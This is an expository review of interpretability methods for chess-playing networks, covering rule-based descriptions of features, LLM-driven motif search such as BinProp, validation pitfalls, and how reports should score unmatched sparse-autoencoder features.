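A feature with "no counterpart" in human chess could be in any of the last three rows of this table:

| What people can supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A name | A passed pawn |
| A short description but no name | An empty square next to a rook in the corner |
| Only a long description | A dozen different conditions joined by "or" |
| No description so far | Most of the factors in AlphaZero's later layers |

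The last row depends on how thoroughly people have searched for a rule. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, an online post, tested one theory of how the Othello network works out which discs flip. The theory failed, but the researcher called this only mild evidence against interpretable rules because the test covered a very specific set of them.

The length of a rule also depends on the words available. A club player can just say "passed pawn", but a beginner needs a sentence of explanation and a programmer needs several lines of Python to define it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that existing words may be enough to describe any machine concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome.

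AlphaZero's concepts belong in one of the last two rows. Schut and colleagues warn that any label oversimplifies these concepts, and they write that a truly novel one may need a new term. Their rough label for one concept, manoeuvres that span the whole board, would also fit many unrelated moves, so it couldn't serve as a rule. A longer description might work, but somebody would have to write and test it.

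### Searching for chess motifs with a language model

A language model can write candidate rules much faster than a person. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) use one to find ideas that explain why a chess engine rates one move higher than another. In their method, BinProp, the language model writes "motifs", which are rules written as Python functions.

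They collected 100,000 winning positions, in which Stockfish gives the player to move an advantage worth 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and 100,000 losing positions with a disadvantage of the same size. The model proposes one motif at each of 100 steps, and a program measures how well the motif separates the two sets:

$$\Delta(f) = \Pr[f = 1 \mid \text{winning}] - \Pr[f = 1 \mid \text{losing}]$$

For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so $\Delta$ is 56 percentage points. The program keeps a motif only if $\Delta$ is above one point.

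The motif must also differ from the ones already in the collection. If more than 70% of the winning positions where the new motif is true also satisfy an existing motif, the program rejects the new one, unless it has a larger $\Delta$ and can replace the old one. One proposal was true in 10,870 winning positions, and the player to move was ahead in material in all of them. Its $\Delta$ was only 9.7 points, so the program rejected it.

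To test the motifs, Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games. Stockfish played on from each position, both after the best move and after a weaker one. This gave "positive" positions, which keep the advantage, and "negative" ones, which don't. A motif that explains the best move well should be true in the positive positions and false in the negative ones.

A motif can pass this test for a trivial reason. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two groups but explains little about why one side stands better. Press and Golubev catch such motifs with "nearby negatives", which begin with the best move and follow the same line of play until a weaker move near the end gives away the advantage. Black still has a pawn on d6, so the motif is still true when it should be false.

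They then measured each motif's accuracy on eight new positions of each kind. The motif's generalization score is the lowest of the three accuracies, so a motif that is wrong on every nearby negative scores zero. The table compares BinProp, which picks up to three motifs from its collection, with simply asking the same model to write three motifs after seeing four positives and four negatives:

| Language model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
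|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |

All eight models in the study improved, although DeepSeek's gain is small enough to be luck.

The scores are useful for comparing methods, but they are low. A function that guessed at random, independently for each board, would average about 0.35. Each of its three accuracies would be around 50%, and the lowest would usually be a little less. Real motifs can score lower because they tend to give the same answer on similar boards, so they often get a whole group wrong.

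Fifteen titled players also compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the players may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time.

Some of the motifs are very long. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas, and one of them can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. Opus 5 scored almost as well with 30 motifs, 20 of which focus on a single idea. One of Opus 5's motifs is true if the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Players probably have no name for this, but they could understand it immediately.

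BinProp does not examine a network's internals. Press and Golubev note that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning, and Stockfish may reach its evaluation without computing anything like the motif. They also applied the method to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three motifs that are true after that move but not after KataGo's three preferred alternatives. These motifs could help people discuss the move, but they are not evidence of what AlphaGo computed.

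### Turning the search on a feature

The same kind of search could look for a rule that describes a feature. As a proposal, a researcher could replace the winning positions with ones where the feature fires, and the losing positions with ones where it doesn't. The measure of separation would become

$$\Delta_i(r) = \Pr[r = 1 \mid \text{feature } i \text{ fires}] - \Pr[r = 1 \mid \text{feature } i \text{ does not fire}]$$

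where $r$ is the proposed rule. The first term is the rule's recall if one treats the feature's firing as the thing to predict, and the second is its rate of false alarms.

Like Zhang's balanced samples, this measure is too lenient for a feature that rarely fires. The invented feature fires on 300 of 10,000 positions. If a language model proposes a rule that is true in 240 of those 300 and in 485 of the other 9,700, $\Delta_i$ is 80% − 5%, or 75 percentage points, which looks excellent. But the feature fires in only a third of the 725 positions where the rule is true, so F1 is 0.47. The search should therefore use F1, measured on an ordinary mix of positions.

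The overlap check would compare each proposal with the existing list of rules, in case the model has only rewritten one of them. In shorter trial runs of BinProp with four models, removing this check lowered every model's score. Showing each model the positions where its earlier motifs had failed helped only one of the four, so some parts of the loop may not be useful.

Near misses are easy to make for a feature, because the researcher can run the network on any board. A program can start from a position where the feature fires, then remove or move one piece at a time until the feature stops firing. If removing a bishop from d3 switches the feature off, but the proposed rule is still true without the bishop, the rule is missing something.

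Current language models may not be good enough to write such a rule. Lin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that language models still struggled to interpret Leela's features reliably, even when given the board, the squares where the feature was active and, for attention features, the squares that contributed most. They suggest that more agentic methods may be needed, such as letting a model run its own experiments. Fable 5's score of 0.031 when asked directly is consistent with this. Given a few boards, it tended to pick out superficial details, such as White's queen on d1. A search with feedback might work better on Leela's features, but BinProp's results come from a different task.

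### Replacing part of a network with a program

The closest existing work is on language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs for attention heads, the parts of a network that control how much each word draws on the others. It produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. The researchers then measured how much each program's attention pattern overlapped with the real one. With the best program for each head, the overlap averaged 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B.

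The best program for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads was one the model had written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general. For chess, this suggests keeping every rule a search produces and trying it on other features.

They also tested the programs by substituting them for heads in the network. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Using programs from the wrong category did far more damage. In TinyLlama, though, deleting the best-matched heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. The network hardly depended on those heads, so the replacement test can't show much about them.

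Singh and colleagues replaced neurons in an Othello network with the decision trees that described them, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, accuracy fell sharply.

A researcher could apply this test to a rule for a chess feature:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \big(c_i\, r(b) - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

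Substituting the rule removes the feature's actual contribution and adds a fixed amount $c_i$, such as the feature's average strength when it fires, whenever the rule $r$ is true of the board $b$. If ablating the feature changes the network's move probabilities by 0.20 on some measure of distance, and substituting the rule changes them by 0.05, the rule preserves 75% of the feature's effect on those probabilities.

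### The danger of circular validation

If a language model writes a rule from the 300 positions where a feature fires, a match between the rule and the feature on those same positions proves very little, because the model wrote the rule to fit them. BinProp allows functions of up to 12,000 characters, which is enough to store a code for each of the 300 positions. Adding such a rule to a validation list could also raise a dictionary's coverage score without improving the dictionary.

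The basic remedy is to test the rule on positions that weren't used to write it. These should come from other games, because two positions from the same game can be almost identical. Near misses make the test harder, as they do in BinProp.

Constructed boards can separate conditions that usually occur together. White's castled king on g1 often has a rook beside it on f1, so a rule about the king and a rule about the rook might fit a feature equally well in real games. The researcher can set up boards with only the king or only the rook in place and see which one activates the feature. Changing as little as possible helps keep the activations within their normal range.

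A penalty for length discourages rules that memorize. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes measuring the conciseness of a sparse autoencoder's explanation in bits. For a rule, one could add the bits needed to write it down to the bits needed to correct its mistakes:

$$\text{cost} = L(r) + \log_2\binom{725}{240} + \log_2\binom{9275}{60}$$

The numbers come from the invented rule above. $L(r)$ is the length of the rule in bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to identify which 240 of the rule's 725 positions make the feature fire, and the third is the number needed to identify the 60 firings that the rule misses among the other 9,275 positions. Together, these two terms come to about 1,180 bits. Without a rule, listing the feature's 300 firings among 10,000 positions would take about 1,940 bits. The rule therefore shortens the description only if it takes less than about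 760 bits, or 95 characters at 8 bits each. If the same proportions held over a million positions, this limit would be about 100 times higher, so a much longer rule would be worthwhile.

Like testing many features, trying many rules lets some useless ones pass by luck, so the researcher should score only the winner on the final test positions. In Press and Golubev's results, BinProp's average score across the eight models was 0.235. Using the test answers to pick the best of each model's chosen motifs raised it to 0.356, and using them to pick the best from all eight models raised it to 0.660. Press and Golubev suggest that better selection could improve the method, but some of the increase probably comes from choosing motifs that scored well by luck.

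Finally, people have to be able to use the rule. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe language-model features in a small formal language, using the number of components as a rough measure of complexity. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of features and asked for three phrases that would activate each one and a near miss that wouldn't. For 9 of 12 features, people did at least as well with the formal descriptions as with ordinary prose. But some formal descriptions were too short. "Musician" described a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, but wrongly implied that it would also fire strongly on "guitarist". A similar test in chess could ask players to read a rule and set up positions on which the feature should and shouldn't fire.

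A rule that passes all these tests describes when a feature fires. It may still describe a mistake, or an idea that players already know. But a researcher can use it to look for the pattern without running the network. For example, a program could search grandmaster games for positions that satisfy the rule and check whether the players seem to act on it.

### New words for machine concepts

People can make a long, accurate rule easier to use by giving it a name. Suppose the rules for 20 features all contain the same 200-character test, which takes up 4,000 characters in total. If a programmer defines the test once and gives it a 10-character name, the total falls to about 400.

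Hewitt and colleagues argue that understanding AI will require new words. A successful word is general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. They also think new words can reduce confirmation bias. If researchers call a chess feature "king in danger" because it resembles that concept, they may assume it matches what players mean by the phrase. They are more likely to check if the name is unfamiliar. But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

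*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs that belong to it. For a chess feature, that set would be the positions where it fires. Researchers can then choose what to name by measuring how much a machine's concepts overlap with human ones. Sets that no human label covers are candidates for new words.

With language models, researchers can also ask the model what a new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to the language model Gemma and trained only the numbers that represent those words, using examples of a concept such as flattery or short answers. They then asked Gemma to define each word, and tested the definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words moved Gemma's behaviour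 92% of the way to that of the training examples, and Gemma's longer definitions moved it 83%.

Some of the descriptions passed tests on machines but made no sense to people. One new word meant a single-sentence answer, and Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini. Unlike Gemma, Leela doesn't use language, so nobody can ask it to define a feature.

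Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles, so they didn't need new words. But chess players have already put one of AlphaZero's ideas into words. Press and Golubev mention the "march of the rook's pawn", which chess masters noticed in AlphaZero's games. When the enemy king has castled kingside, AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn as far as h6 to restrict the king's movement. Players can recognize this idea without seeing the network's activations.

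## How should a validation report score unmatched features?

A report can count unmatched features as failures, leave them out, list them as undecided, or sort them by further tests. Sorting is the most informative choice but takes the most work, and it only works if the researcher knows how often the tests give wrong results. Features that the tests can't classify should stay in the report as undecided.

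### Four policies

The case for counting unmatched features as failures is that researchers build dictionaries to understand a network, and a feature nobody can describe doesn't help with that. The policy also lowers a dictionary's score for junk features, which coverage (the average best fit to each rule) ignores. Automated interpretability scores work similarly, because a feature that a language model can't describe lowers the dictionary's average. But a match may fail because of a problem with the rule rather than the feature. Lin and colleagues call their validation "inherently conservative", since it counts a weak activation on an irrelevant square as an error.

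Coverage and board reconstruction leave out unmatched features. Karvonen and colleagues write that researchers can identify the best training method by whether it scores highly on both. The best argument for leaving unmatched features out is that scores against known answers are hard to fake. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model autoencoders, compares dictionaries from a trained network with dictionaries from a random one. The trained network's dictionaries did much better on most tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automated descriptions. But such a score covers only the features that match the list of known concepts.

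Listing unmatched features as undecided avoids guessing why they don't match. In chess, Monroe and colleagues come closest to this, since they kept the features they couldn't interpret in their sample of 40. Zhang's Othello thesis also has a separate class, but its name implies that the list of rules is at fault. But if a report gives only a count of undecided features, readers can't tell whether those features are noise or unfinished work.

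Schut and colleagues are the clearest supporters of sorting. They object that interpretability research has tried to "shoehorn" what machines know into what people already know, and add that players who study AlphaZero's games by hand still see them through human concepts. Their method generated candidate concept vectors, then filtered them for teachability and novelty. A researcher could sort dictionary features the same way. Lin and colleagues' call for a taxonomy also favours sorting. They want to know how many types of feature exist and whether clear boundaries separate them. If the types shade into each other, the counts will depend on the cut-offs, so a report has to state the cut-offs it used.

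### Two dictionaries with the same coverage

In this invented example, dictionaries A and B have 1,000 features each. Both have a coverage of 0.60 on a list of 200 rules, but A has 300 unmatched features and B has 700.

Ordinary causes, such as missing rules and split features, explain 200 of the unmatched features in A and 400 in B, leaving 100 in A and 300 in B. The researcher then tests whether the remaining features return after retraining, change the network's moves when ablated, and improve predictions of the game's result. None of A's 100 passes all three tests, but 50 of B's 300 do.

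| Policy | Before the extra work | After the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | A leads, 70% to 30% | A leads, 70% to 35%, even if B's 50 count as successes |
| Leave out | Tie at 0.60 | Tie at 0.60 |
| List as undecided | No ranking (300 undecided in A, 700 in B) | No ranking (100 undecided in A, 250 in B) |
| Sort by further tests | No ranking yet | B leads, 50 candidates to none |

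A's high match rate is less impressive than it looks because many of its features match the same rules. With 200 rules, at most 200 features can be the best fit for a rule, so at least 500 of A's 700 matched features match a rule that another feature fits at least as well. At least 100 of B's matched features are redundant in the same way.

Which dictionary is better depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to trace how the network handles checks and pins might prefer A, because it has fewer unexplained features to sort through. One looking for ideas that players lack should choose B.

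### What selection by matches rewards

Researchers usually train many dictionaries and keep one, so the score they use to choose it affects which features anyone sees. Jiao and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes for Maia-2 and measured how well the best feature for each of 93 labelled chess concepts picked out the positions where the concept was present. They stopped training when this score no longer improved and kept the version with the highest total. They used this score because accurate copying of the activations doesn't show whether a dictionary captures the structure of chess.

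This made sense for their purpose of finding and strengthening features for known concepts. They also kept the 93 concepts separate from the 172 used in their main experiments, although both lists include open files and captures on certain squares. But they would have had no reason to continue training that added features for an idea on neither list without improving the fit to the 93 concepts.

Jiao and colleagues' score ignores unmatched features, but selecting by match rate would penalize them. In the example above, that would mean choosing A and discarding all 50 of B's candidates. The extreme case is a dictionary made from Karvonen and colleagues' linear probes. Its coverage would be almost perfect and nearly every feature would match a rule, but it could only contain concepts the researchers had thought of beforehand.

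One remedy is to choose the dictionary by measures that don't use the rules, such as how accurately it reconstructs the activations and how stable it is across runs, and to compare it with the researcher's list only afterwards. These measures also have faults, but they don't bias the choice towards that list.

### Are dictionaries better at finding unknown concepts?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that researchers have often tested dictionaries on the wrong task. They discuss two large comparisons, one using 113 classification tasks and the other 500 concepts, in which researchers named each concept in advance and simpler methods matched or beat dictionaries. Dictionaries did better when the task was to find the concept. For example, they helped researchers find which themes in news headlines attract readers. They also showed that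 when a language model had just ended a line of verse with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit", the rhyme it went on to use, was already active.

If this is right, the coverage metric evaluates dictionaries where they have the least advantage. In Karvonen and colleagues' results, linear probes trained on each rule scored far higher than the best dictionary, which fits this argument.

However, Peng, Movva and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher couldn't have named the relevant concept beforehand. They point out that the concept may be perfectly familiar once revealed. Their argument is therefore a good reason to examine unmatched features, but not to expect ideas outside the human vocabulary.

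They also acknowledge that some researchers may think the most important problems involve known concepts, such as steering a model towards a particular behaviour. Others may find the division too neat, because dictionaries sometimes do well on known concepts too. A more serious difficulty is that a chess idea nobody has noticed may well be rare, and Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries mostly missed rare features.

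### When every failure counts as a discovery

If a researcher counts each matched feature as a success and each unmatched one as a discovery, no dictionary could count against the method. Most features of a network with random weights would probably match no rule, so the researcher would have to credit that network with more discoveries than one that can play chess.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this kind of mistake to a well-known brain-scanning study. The researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations, and standard analyses of its brain scans found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives and reporting the uncertainty. For an unmatched chess feature, the obvious alternatives are a dictionary artifact, a missing rule and a mistake by the network.

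Peng, Movva and colleagues think that discoveries from dictionaries are easy to check. Once a researcher has put a concept into words, people or language models can label the data for it directly, without using the feature. The researcher can then test, for example, whether headlines about protests attract more readers. Until somebody describes the concept, though, the researcher has to make some other prediction that could fail.

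Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an example of such predictions in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that language models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of these, starting with the most common. If so, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. They tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes, which went up to about 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older method.

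The theory requires researchers to choose a suitable number of features that can be active at once, so a supporter could blame a failed prediction on a poor choice. Still, it suggests a useful test for chess. Before retraining, a researcher could predict that a particular unmatched feature will reappear in larger dictionaries and in dictionaries trained on different games, and drop the claim if it doesn't.

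### Hiding known rules

Sorting depends on how many real features the tests miss and how many artifacts they let through. Nobody knows which unmatched features are real, but a researcher can create some cases with known answers by hiding rules. No published study seems to have done this with a game-playing network, so the following is a proposal:

1. Choose rules that a trained network represents and an untrained one doesn't. "The player to move is in check" is suitable, but "the player to move has a queen" is not, because features of a random network match it almost as well.
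2. Remove these rules from the list, together with any that say nearly the same thing. Train and select the dictionary without using them.
3. Collect the features that matched only the hidden rules, which are now unmatched.
4. Mix them with decoys, which are unmatched features from a dictionary trained on a random-weight network.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know which are which to run the whole procedure, then count how many of each kind pass.

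Random networks make imperfect decoys because ablating one of their features will also change their output, even though that output is meaningless as chess. A second set of decoys could come from partly random dictionaries, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, trained on the real chess network. A few of those features will match real concepts by chance, so this set would make the tests look slightly worse than they are.

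Suppose that 60 of 100 hidden-rule features pass all the tests, along with 2 of 200 decoys. In the invented example, 50 of B's 300 unexplained features passed. If $r$ of the 300 are real, then

$$0.60\,r + 0.01\,(300 - r) = 50$$

which gives an $r$ of about 80. Around 48 of the 50 candidates would be real, and the tests would have missed another 32. If 5% of decoys had passed instead of 1%, about 12 of the 50 would probably be false. The number of decoys matters as well, because 2 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%. A random network's dictionary can supply thousands of decoys, so the main cost is testing them.

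The estimate also assumes that unlisted ideas are as easy to detect as hidden rules. Unlisted ideas may be rarer or more complicated, so the researcher should hide some rare rules and report those results separately.

Hiding rules also shows how well people recognize familiar ideas. A chess player shown positions where the "in check" feature fires should identify it immediately. If players often fail to identify the hidden rules, their failure to recognize other unmatched features is weak evidence that those features are novel. Passing the tests wouldn't make a feature novel either, since players already know every hidden rule.

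For the prediction test, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, a statistical relative of decoys. A knockoff is a synthetic copy that resembles a feature statistically but adds no information about the outcome. The researcher gives a model both versions and keeps only the features that are clearly more useful than their copies. If 60 features beat their copies by some margin and 5 copies beat their features by the same margin, the standard estimate of the share of false discoveries is (5 + 1)/60, or 10%. A common way of making the copies assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which fits dictionary features poorly because they are zero in most positions.

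### Similar tests on images

The nearest precedent is from image recognition. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries without labels and checked whether the dictionaries contained features that matched known categories. In photographs with labelled objects, an ordinary autoencoder had a reasonably accurate feature for 26% of the categories, and the best type of autoencoder had one for 58%. Three older methods reached at most 8%. In pictures of fish, the dictionary's features matched common body parts more reliably than rare ones.

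Beattie and colleagues used some of the labels to choose among dictionaries, so the labels were not completely hidden. They also used labels to find the best feature for each category. The experiment therefore shows that the features existed, but not that a researcher without labels would have noticed them.

Beattie and colleagues' butterfly experiment is closer to the proposal. They ranked features by how well they separated pairs of lookalike butterflies, using only the butterflies' names, and an expert on the team examined the top five for each of three pairs. Depending on the pair, 60–100% of these features corresponded to traits biologists already use to tell the two butterflies apart. The experiment included no decoys, so the result doesn't show how often the expert would have found a known trait in a meaningless feature. Beattie and colleagues say finding unknown traits remains future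 work.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes hiding a concept from the dictionary instead of from the list. The researchers removed all pictures of one fish, the tench, from an autoencoder's training data. They suggest that a concept may be new if the dictionary represents it badly while the others are unaffected. But measuring how well the dictionary represents tench requires labelled pictures of tench, and nobody would have labelled examples of an undiscovered concept.

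### A reporting template

The right-hand column continues the invented example of dictionary B:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule list and its source | 200 rules from earlier chess studies, not used to select the dictionary |
| Standard for a match | F1 of at least 0.50 on new positions |
| Features scored | 1,000, with those that rarely fire counted separately |
| Matched | 300 (30%), compared with 4% for a random-weight network |
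| Explained by ordinary causes | 400 (40%): 150 missing or badly drawn rules, 130 split or absorbed features, 70 combined rules, 50 that track notation, game phase or output |
| Left for further tests | 300 (30%) |
| Return after retraining | 180 |
| Change the network's output | 150 |
| Improve predictions of the result | 80 |
| Pass all three tests | 50 (5%) |
| Known cases that pass all three | 60 of 100 hidden-rule features, 2 of 200 decoys |
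| Remainder, undecided | 250 (25%) |

The three tests need separate rows because different combinations of results mean different things. For example, a feature that is stable and affects the network's moves but doesn't help predict game results could be part of a mistake, like KataGo's misjudgment of circular groups. All shares should be calculated from the same total number of features, or a report could make its remainder look small by dropping features along the way.

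Few researchers could run every test on all the features that Lin and colleagues extracted from Leela, but a random sample is enough to estimate the shares. In a sample of 400 features, an estimate of 25% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.
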